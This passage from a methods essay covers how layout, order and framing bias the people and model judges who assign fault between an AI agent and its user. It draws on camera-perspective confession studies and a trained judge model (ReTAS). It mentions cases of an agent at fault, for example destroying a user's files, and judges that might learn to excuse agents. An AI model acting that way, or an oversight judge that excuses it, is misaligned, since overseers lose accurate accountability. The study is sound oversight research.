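- **Size:** the trace or the user's messages are in larger type.
- **Panels:** the trace or the user's messages start folded shut.

Raters have to open both panels before they can answer, and a program can confirm that every version contains exactly the same lines. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is a view effect. Type size doesn't affect a model judge, so the project can instead vary the order, the turn in which the record appears, or the role in the system prompt.

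A separate coin toss for each of the three features produces eight versions. The experiment doesn't need eight full-sized groups, because each comparison uses the whole sample. For example, half of all raters see the trace first and half see it last, whatever the type size.

### What raters answer

Raters should score the model's fault and the user's fault on separate scales from 0 to 100, then say which party was more at fault and how confident they are. Separate scales let raters give both parties high scores. When the user ordered the hacking in Carro and Lagnado's story, the average blame for the two parties added up to 134, which would have been impossible if participants had been asked to divide 100 points between the two.

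The forced choice is useful because it can be marked right or wrong when only one party failed, but it can also make a slight leaning look like a firm opinion. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers and score each answer separately. The models kept choosing winners even though the scores they gave the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. The scales and the confidence rating help show when a choice reflects only a slight leaning.

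Researchers who plant a fault know who failed, but not how many points of fault that party deserves. They therefore have to measure error on the scales by whether the party at fault scored higher, and by how much more fault the model received when it had failed than when the user had. The scoring must also penalise raters who blame everyone. On a benchmark for identifying which of several agents were faulty, Xu and Gao found that naming all of them every time scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost level with GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, naming all of them scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

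### Blame and accuracy

The view effect is the average difference in the model's fault between two views of the same cases:

View effect = (1/J) × Σ (M_jA − M_jB)

Here J is the number of cases, and M_jA and M_jB are the average fault that raters gave the model in case j under views A and B. If three cases average 70, 45 and 30 under view A and 62, 41 and 30 under view B, the differences are 8, 4 and 0, and the view effect is 4 points. The same calculation for the user's fault shows whether blame moved between the model and the user or increased overall.

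A view effect doesn't show which view is better. The invented figures below illustrate why the known answers are necessary. They assume that the overseer must blame either the agent or the user, and that each was solely at fault in half the cases.

| Layout (invented figures) | Blamed the agent when it was at fault | Blamed the agent when the user was at fault | Blamed the agent overall | Correct overall |
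|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 60% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| Layout P | 85% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Layout Q | 75% | 45% | 60% | 65% |

Both new layouts raise blame on the agent by 15 points. Layout P also raises accuracy, perhaps by making an important line easier to find, so raters using the old layout were blaming agents too little. Layout Q only makes raters more willing to blame the agent, so their accuracy rises when the agent is at fault and falls by the same amount when the user is. A project that had planted faults only in the agent's conduct would have seen accuracy under Q rise from 60% to 75% and would probably have adopted it.

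### How many people and how many cases

The number of people depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually express this as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

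The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%, which statisticians call power. For d = 0.43, the gap in judged intent between body camera and dashboard camera footage in Turner and colleagues' first experiment, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.185 ≈ 85 people per group. For d = 0.30, it gives 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 174. The formula gives slightly smaller groups than an exact calculation. For d = 0.50, it gives 63 people per group, while Carro and Lagnado's power analysis gave 64.

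Nobody knows how large the effect of a text display is, and a layout may well affect people less than a camera does, so 0.30 is a safer target than 0.43. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, blame ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 24 for the AI and 35 for the user, so d = 0.43 would be about 10 points of blame for the AI or 15 for the user. With 85 people per group, the margin of error on a difference in the AI's blame would be about 7 points either way. A result of zero would therefore not rule out a shift of 5 points.

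Detecting an interaction, such as a change in the trace's effect between user contexts, takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. For d = 0.43, the total rises from 170 to 680.

These figures assume that each person rates one case. Asking 85 people to rate ten cases each produces 850 ratings, but a harsh rater will be harsh in all ten, so the later ratings add less information than the first. Suppose stable differences between raters account for 30% of the variation in ratings. If each rater sees only one view, the 850 ratings are worth:

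850 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 230 independent ratings

A better design randomly assigns half of each rater's cases to one view and half to the other. A harsh rater then raises the average blame in both views equally. No rater should see the same case in both views, since they would remember their first answer.

Ratings of the same case are also related, because all the raters are reacting to the same story. A display might raise the fault assigned to the model by 15 points in a case with a damning remark and do nothing in a case without one. Suppose the display's true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 8 points. With four cases, the average effect is uncertain by about 8/√4 = 4 points, no matter how many people take part. With 25 cases, that falls to 1.6 points. Adding cases may therefore help more than adding raters when drawing general conclusions about a display.

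A mixed model handles both problems by letting each rater and each case have its own average:

F_ij = μ + V·x_ij + r_i + c_j + s_j·x_ij + e_ij

F_ij is the fault that rater i assigns to the AI model in case j, μ is the overall average under view B, and x_ij is 1 for view A and 0 for view B. V is the average view effect, r_i is the rater's harshness, c_j is how bad the AI model looks in case j, s_j is how far the view effect in that case departs from V, and e_ij is everything else. Turner and colleagues used a similar statistical model in a study where each participant watched four incidents, with the camera view chosen separately for each.

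### A paired test for model judges

A model judge can assess the same case in both views, because nothing carries over between separate conversations. Each case then yields a pair of verdicts, and McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the verdicts differ. If the view has no effect, those differences are equally likely to go in either direction.

Li and colleagues' role-swap experiment supplies some counts to try this on. On the records with a person, GPT-5 changed 22 verdicts in one direction and 1 in the other:

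z = (22 − 1) / √(22 + 1) ≈ 4.4

Values beyond about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance, and a split as lopsided as 22 to 1 would occur about six times in a million with a fair coin. GPT-5.1's counts were 5 and 1. With so few disagreements it is better to count the possibilities exactly. Six coin tosses can fall in 64 ways, and 7 of those have at least five heads. Doubling this to allow for a lopsided result in either direction gives:

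p = 2 × 7/64 ≈ 0.22

The second result doesn't establish a bias, but it doesn't rule one out either, because with only six disagreements, only a 6–0 split would have passed the 5% threshold. With a few more disagreements, the split doesn't have to be unanimous to pass. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight disagreements one way and one the other, where p is about 0.04.

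*Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a comparison of two judging methods on 400 cases needs about 40 to 50 disagreements to have 80% power to detect an improvement of four or five percentage points. It also reports seven such tests without correcting for their number. If none of the seven methods had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one "significant" result. A project should choose its main comparison before collecting data.

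### Flips, net shifts and plain inconsistency

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, while the net shift is the number in one direction minus the number in the other, so the two measures can rank judges differently. On Li and colleagues' two-agent records, GPT-5 flipped more often than GPT-5.1 (33 times versus 26) but had a smaller net shift (13 versus 20), because its flips split 23 to 10 and GPT-5.1's split 23 to 3.

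A model can give different answers when it sees the same thing twice, so some flips are not caused by a change in the view. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a clinical agent the same patient descriptions ten times. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had supplied no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A judge asked who was at fault may be similarly inconsistent if it is given no definition of fault.

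Bellibatlu and colleagues also show how this inconsistency combines with a real effect. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the judge blames the agent in a given case under each view. Two runs under view A disagree with probability f_A = 2p_A(1 − p_A), and likewise for view B. The expected flip rate between the views is then:

½(f_A + f_B) + (p_A − p_B)²

Suppose a judge blames the agent 50% of the time under one view and 60% under the other. Two runs under the same view disagree 50% of the time for the first view and 48% for the second, an average of 49%. The 10-point shift adds only 0.1², or 1 percentage point, so the expected flip rate between views is 50%. Someone who compared that with the 49% average would conclude that the display had no effect. Given enough cases, the direction of the flips would reveal the shift.

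*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on clean and garbled versions of the same text. It counts separately how often a judge starts seeing bias and how often a judge stops, then tests whether the two counts are equal. Each judge's verdict on the clean text serves as its baseline, which allows for differences between judges. But a single baseline verdict is partly due to chance, so interpreting a flip rate also requires showing judges the same version more than once.

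One run per view is enough to test which way a display shifts blame across many cases, but testing whether it changed the verdict in one particular case takes repeated runs. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict, and on 28% of questions the figure was above 20%. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Those judges are now dated and the answers they compared were deliberately close in quality, so a project should measure its own judge with the settings it will use. People are harder to test repeatedly because they remember a case, but the project can show it to them again after a delay, without telling them their earlier answer.

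### Recording what people read

A display can only have its intended effect if people read it differently, and software can record whether they do. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, November 2025) describes a way to do this without eye-tracking equipment. Each of its 300 participants compared ten pairs of chatbot responses, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it. The program recorded how long the pointer stayed on each word, and the researchers discarded stops shorter than 0.16 seconds or longer than four seconds.

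For the folder case, the same method would measure the share of reading time each rater spent on the trace, the share of words they uncovered in each panel, and the order in which they read. If larger type makes raters spend longer on the trace and also blame the agent more, that supports a salience explanation. If the larger type shifts blame without changing how raters read, they may have taken it as a hint about what the organiser thought important.

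De Langis and colleagues' results also expose a weakness in the second experiment. Participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, and skipped more of the response they rejected (21.7 words on average) than of the one they chose (15.6). The prompt and both responses together averaged only 356 words, so many raters may never reach the last panel of a long incident record. Changing the order of the panels would then change what raters know, and an effect of information would look like an effect of the view. The project can shorten the records, or ask a factual question about each panel before asking for a verdict.

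The recordings can't prove that attention causes blame. Participants went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, compared with 25.4% for the one they rejected. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which looks more like checking a decision than making one. A rater who already suspects the agent may likewise spend longer on its trace, so comparing raters who read a lot of the trace with raters who read little wouldn't isolate the effect of the display. Measuring that effect requires comparing the groups assigned by coin toss.

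Blurring also changes what stands out, since a large heading is less striking when raters have to move the mouse to read it. Some participants complained that the method slowed them down. The main experiment should therefore use the ordinary interface, and a separate group of raters should do the mouse-tracking version. For a model judge, the closest substitute for mouse tracking is a log of which passages it opens or cites.

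### Signs of a faulty test

- **Unequal length.** In the second experiment, any difference in word count means that the versions don't contain the same record. In the first, some difference is unavoidable, so a further group should see irrelevant text of equal length, like the passage about the user's house move. Bellibatlu and colleagues matched the word counts of their patient descriptions after an earlier design had mixed up a patient's English proficiency with the form of the text. They also included control versions with no change, an irrelevant attribute or an unusual word. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning formats differed in length and wording, which may account for part of the differences they found.

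- **Leaked outcomes.** A file called "agent_error_07" gives away the answer, and so does a title such as "Agent destroys user's research". An apology from the agent can do the same if one view places it at the top. Before the experiment begins, someone who hasn't seen the cases should try to guess the planted answers from the titles, file names and first lines alone. If they do better than chance, the cases need rewriting.

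- **Raters guessing the purpose.** Someone who sees the trace in large type in one case and small type in the next may work out what the experiment is about, then resist the display or play along with it. This is the price of showing each rater both views. Changing some harmless features as well, such as colours, makes the pattern harder to spot, and a question at the end can ask what raters thought the study was testing. The best check is to analyse only the first case each person saw. If the effect is absent there and appears only later, guessing is a likely explanation.

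- **Unequal dropout.** In one of Turner and colleagues' online experiments, 425 of the 505 people recruited finished. Losses like that are tolerable if they are similar in every group. If a long trace at the top of the page drives away impatient raters, the people who remain may judge the agent differently for reasons unrelated to the display. The project should report how many people started and finished under each view.

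## Which corrections work

A team that finds a view effect can try to correct the raters or the display. It can warn raters, ask them to concentrate, hold them accountable for their verdicts or hire more experienced ones. It can also change what raters see, so that they have less bias to resist. Researchers have tried both approaches with videotaped confessions, and changing the display has worked much better.

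### Discussion, warnings and effort

Jurors discuss a case before deciding it, and discussion might expose a bias that one person would miss. Lassiter, Beers and colleagues (2002), in *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, tested this with 362 students in 69 groups. Each group judged one of two short mock confessions, presented as a video from one of three camera angles, an audiotape or a transcript. The students discussed whether the confession was voluntary for as long as they liked, then filled in questionnaires alone. Those who had watched the video focused on the suspect still rated the confession as more voluntary, and the suspect as more likely to be guilty, than those who had watched the video focused on the detective.

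The difference in voluntariness was only just significant (p = .05). Every group held a discussion, so the experiment shows that the bias survived discussion but not whether discussion weakened it. The researchers looked informally at the discussions and concluded that nobody had mentioned the camera angle, which is unsurprising because everyone in a group had received the confession in the same format. A panel of AI raters who share an interface would be in the same position.

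In the next experiment, 104 students read statements from witnesses on both sides and watched a burglary confession filmed from behind either the detective or the suspect. Beforehand, an experimenter warned half the groups that the camera angle could affect their judgments and told them to focus on what the two men said and did. On the usual index from 3 to 27, ratings of how voluntary the confession was averaged 19.54 with the suspect in focus and 16.71 with the detective in focus, and the warning did not significantly narrow the gap. Only about 26 people saw each combination of tape and warning, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect even if the warning had halved the bias. But a judge's instruction made no reliable difference in the larger mock trial either.

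In a third experiment, half of 87 students pressed a button whenever the suspect or the detective said or did something significant, a task meant to direct their attention to the content of the confession. The camera still mattered (19.23 against 16.35), and the task made no significant difference. In the group's earlier button experiments, viewers marked more meaningful actions by whichever person the camera favoured, which may explain this result. Concentrating on the content won't help much if the camera has already influenced what seems important. A rater told to read the folder case carefully might just read the agent's reasoning trace more carefully.

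These students may have had too little at stake. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, showed 63 students the re-enactment of Bradley Page's interrogation. They told some of the students that they would have to explain their judgments to a local judge, and booked the appointments. The others expected their answers to stay anonymous.

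| | Suspect-focus tape | Equal-focus tape |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness rating, anonymous | 16.63 | 12.50 |
| Voluntariness rating, accountable | 17.87 | 15.20 |
| Judged the confession voluntary, anonymous | 76% | 43% |
| Judged the confession voluntary, accountable | 73% | 41% |

Accountability made students work harder. Accountable students named an average of 4.33 aspects of the confession as important to their decision, compared with 2.77 for anonymous students, and they connected these in more complex ways. But the camera still shifted their yes-or-no judgments by 32 percentage points, almost the same as the 33 points among anonymous students. The gap in ratings was smaller for accountable students, but not significantly so. In a rating project that checks quality by reading raters' written explanations, those explanations could therefore improve while the bias stays the same.

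### Better judges

Hiring more sophisticated judges doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Lassiter and colleagues' 2005 experiment, the camera influenced students who habitually look for complex explanations as much as it influenced other students. Those who look for complex explanations were also more likely to call the confession voluntary (66% to 41%), a larger difference than the camera made (64% to 45%). Selecting raters for this trait could therefore change who gets the blame without reducing the effect of what they are shown.

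Professional experience doesn't obviously prevent the bias either. Korva, writing about police cameras, notes that Lassiter's group found it in 2007 among experienced judges and other legal professionals. Judges rule on whether confessions are admissible, so the bias can't come only from unfamiliarity with the task.

Lassiter's group explains these failures with an account of "mental contamination" by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke. To correct a bias, people have to know about it, want to correct it, know how large it is, and be able to adjust by that amount. A warning makes people aware of the bias and accountability gives them a reason to correct it, but people can have both and still not know how much to adjust.

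A project that has measured how much its view shifts blame could tell raters the amount, for instance that people who see the trace first give the model 4 more points of fault on average. The warning in the 2002 experiment included no such figure. Even with one, raters who subtracted 4 points from every case would overcorrect where the layout had made no difference.

Warnings might work better for text than for video. The experiments in *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* suggest that the camera's perspective affects what viewers perceive, which is hard to undo afterwards. With a written record, a reader can go back to the user's messages and see that they were short. So warnings are worth testing on written records before anyone relies on them.

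### Equal views and double views

If people can't correct for a biased view, the alternative is not to show it to them. Lassiter and colleagues recommended that American police film both people equally, because equal-focus tapes produced judgments similar to those from audiotapes and transcripts. The result also held in the group-discussion experiment.

New Zealand had already adopted the idea. Its police approved video recording of interviews nationally in the early 1990s. In a letter of November 1993, someone who helped write the policy told the researchers that the police had read their work and then chosen to film officer and suspect in profile. According to Lassiter's group, the policy rested only on the 1986 experiment, which had 24 viewers. Later experiments supported the choice, but the letter gives no evidence of how the camera position affected verdicts. *Police-Induced Confessions*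 (2025), a review led by Kassin, recommended recording whole interrogations from a neutral camera angle.

Equal framing doesn't guarantee equal attention. In three experiments, white viewers' judgments of tapes that gave both people equal focus were still biased when the interrogator was white and the suspect belonged to a minority. Written records could have a similar problem. Even if the agent's trace and the user's messages fill panels of the same size, a remark in the trace such as "I could ask first" will attract more attention than a routine request from the user.

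Another approach is to show two views of the same event. *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019) examined how camera perspective, attention and instructions affect people's understanding of recorded police encounters. According to *The eyes have it* (2024), that study found that body camera footage biased judgments of officers' actions and intent, and that adding a third-person view reduced the bias in some circumstances. A project therefore shouldn't assume that a second view will remove the bias.

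A balanced judgment can also be inaccurate. In the accountability paper, Lassiter's group suggests that the best camera position may be the suspect's own, facing the interrogator, because viewers are then most likely to notice pressure. An AI project could also deliberately choose an unequal view for the sake of accuracy, for example by putting the user's instructions first, if tests on cases with known answers showed that this helped raters identify the party at fault more often. Without such tests, an equal view is the sensible default because the project has no good reason to favour either party.

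### Training a model judge

Developers can train a model judge on thousands of cases, so they can change it far more thoroughly than a court can change a juror. Li and colleagues tried this kind of training after a simpler remedy had disappointing results.

The simpler remedy was to have a model diagnose each failure twice, as a defensive executor and as a critical observer, instead of once with no assigned role. On the questions about financial reports, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.9% for QwQ-32B and from 49.8% to 52.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but fell from 43.7% to 43.1% for GLM-4.6. Results on the database questions were similar, except that Qwen3-30B-A3B gained more (47.7% to 55.6%). GLM-4.6 changed its diagnosis with its role in 52.7% of the financial cases, and asking for both diagnoses did not resolve that inconsistency.

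The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reconcile the two roles. They called the result ReTAS, after the three steps of its reasoning: thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The training went as follows:

1. **Label the causes.** The researchers labelled failures on the financial and database questions as external or internal, according to whether the retrieved material was sufficient. The remaining cases were correct answers with no failure to explain.
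2. **Write examples from both roles.** For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote one piece of reasoning that began as a defensive actor and another that began as a critical reviewer. Each stated the role's first reaction (thesis), checked it against the evidence (antithesis) and reached a conclusion (synthesis). Both had to reach the same one.
3. **Imitate the examples.** Qwen3-4B went through them three times, learning to reproduce the format and the conclusions.
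4. **Practise with rewards.** The model then wrote eight attempts at each case, and the training favoured the attempts that scored better than the others in the group.

The score for each attempt was:

R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

R₁ rewards following the three-step format, R₂ rewards identifying the right cause, and R₃ rewards answering the original question correctly. In 16.8% of the financial cases, the model without R₂ blamed the agent only when playing the observer, compared with 5.4% for the full method. So rewarding correct answers was not enough to make the model's diagnoses consistent.

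The table shows how much each stage contributed. As before, "expected flips" are cases where the model blamed the agent only in the observer role.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Financial: accuracy | Financial: expected flips | Database: accuracy | Database: expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
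| Trained on examples only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Trained on examples and rewards (ReTAS) | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came before the reward stage. That stage more than halved the expected flips on financial cases but made almost no difference on database cases. The finished model's verdict still changed with its role in 12.4% of financial cases and 21.9% of database cases, counting changes in both directions.

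ReTAS diagnosed failures more accurately than three larger models, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, but it had been trained on thousands of similar cases, while they were only prompted. Li and colleagues compared ReTAS with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only on answering the original questions, and both did better than ReTAS on the financial set. The results don't show that ReTAS is better than the strongest models at assigning fault. The researchers also didn't train a model on the correct labels alone, which would have shown whether the three-step reasoning was necessary.

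The database result is also weaker than it looks. Of the 1,034 database cases in the test set, 672 had no failure. If the accuracy figure covers all three labels, a judge that always answered "no failure" would score 65.0%, higher than ReTAS's 61.4%. The most common label covers only 42.1% of the financial test cases, so the 71.2% accuracy there is more convincing.

Li and colleagues also ran their benchmark of arguable failures on the model trained on financial cases. On the records with two agents, it made 11 expected flips out of 100, compared with 29 for the original Qwen3-4B. On the records with a person, it blamed the agent less often than the other models did. The researchers take this as a sign that it no longer favoured the user. They may be right, but these cases have no right answers, so a new tendency to excuse agents would produce the same result.

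Training took little computing time, about nine hours on two graphics processors for the reward stage and less than an hour for the imitation stage. Producing labelled cases would take much more effort. Li and colleagues could label a cause by checking whether a document was missing, but no such check will divide fault between an agent and a user. A developer could start with cases that contain planted faults, though the model might learn to recognise planted faults.

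### A ranked choice

For most projects, the best order is to equalise the display, record verdicts before and after revealing the model's reasoning, assign separate reviewers to separate views, and finally rely on warnings.

**Equalising the display** means giving the parties similar space, using the same layout for every response, and varying the order where one party has to come first. It ranks first because it doesn't depend on raters noticing or resisting the display's influence. It mostly takes design work, though some detail is lost when entries have to be short. The strongest evidence comes from studies of people watching interrogations. AI debates provide some support for balancing the speaking order, but the timeline with a column for each party is untested.

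**Asking for a verdict before and after the reasoning** means each rater must make a second judgment and take time to read the reasoning. *Law and (rec)order* describes a similar practice in policing, where a minority of forces make officers give a statement before they watch footage of an incident, so that their memory remains a separate source of evidence. The paper also accepts that watching the footage first may make the statement more accurate. Likewise, a rater's second verdict may be better than the first.

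If a rater gives the agent 45 points of fault before reading the trace and 65 afterwards, the rater should state on the form which line made the difference. If the rater cites the agent's remark that "old exports" might still be in use, a reviewer can check whether it justifies the increase. If the rater cites nothing new, the project should keep the 45. This can fail because people don't always know what changed their minds. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment also showed that a first verdict doesn't fully protect the second.

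**Separate reviewers for separate views** means giving two people the same complete file, with the agent's record first for one and the user's first for the other. If each received only half the file, they might disagree just because they knew different facts. Simple averages from the camera studies offer some support for this approach. In the experiment on Page's confession, the suspect-focus and detective-focus ratings averaged 18.31, close to the equal-focus rating of 18.14. For the 1986 coercion ratings, the average was 4.94 and the equal-focus rating was 4.75. The gap was larger for Peter Reilly's confession, with an average of 10.06 and an equal-focus rating of 11.60.

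However, averaging hides where the reviewers disagreed, which is the most useful information. If two reviewers read each of 100 incidents and a third reads the 30 on which they disagree, the total is 230 reviews, compared with 100 for a single reviewer. The third reviewer should look for the passage that each of the others relied on. Agreement between the first two is less reassuring than it seems if both versions of the file leave out the developer. Nobody has tested this procedure on fault between an AI system and its user.

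**Warnings** take only a sentence or two, so adding them does little harm, but a project's team may treat the warning as a solution and stop looking for the bias. The experiments on warnings, discussion and accountability all involved people judging people. For model judges, Li and colleagues say that an instruction to "be objective" typically produces defensive justifications, but they report no test of this claim.

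The order changes where extra reviews are unusually cheap or an error is unusually costly.

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters producing training labels | Same layout and similar length for both responses | Verdicts before and after the trace, with only the first used for training | Separate reviewers for a sample of cases | Written warning |
| Debate judges | One evidence file, equal word limits and balanced order | Verdicts before and after the arguments | Separate panels for each order, with disagreements examined | Written warning |
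| Incident reviewers | One timeline with a column for each party | Separate reviewers, starting from different parties' records | Verdicts before and after the trace | Written warning |
| Model judges | New conversation and a neutral role | Separate runs with different orders and roles, with disagreements sent to a person | Separate runs with and without the trace | Instruction to be objective |

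Separate reviewers move up to second place for incidents because there are fewer cases and each matters more. They would be too expensive for thousands of training labels. With a model judge, a second run costs little, and the first verdict won't carry over to it. Training a judge as Li and colleagues did makes sense only for a developer with many similar cases whose causes are known, and the trained judge would still need separate runs.
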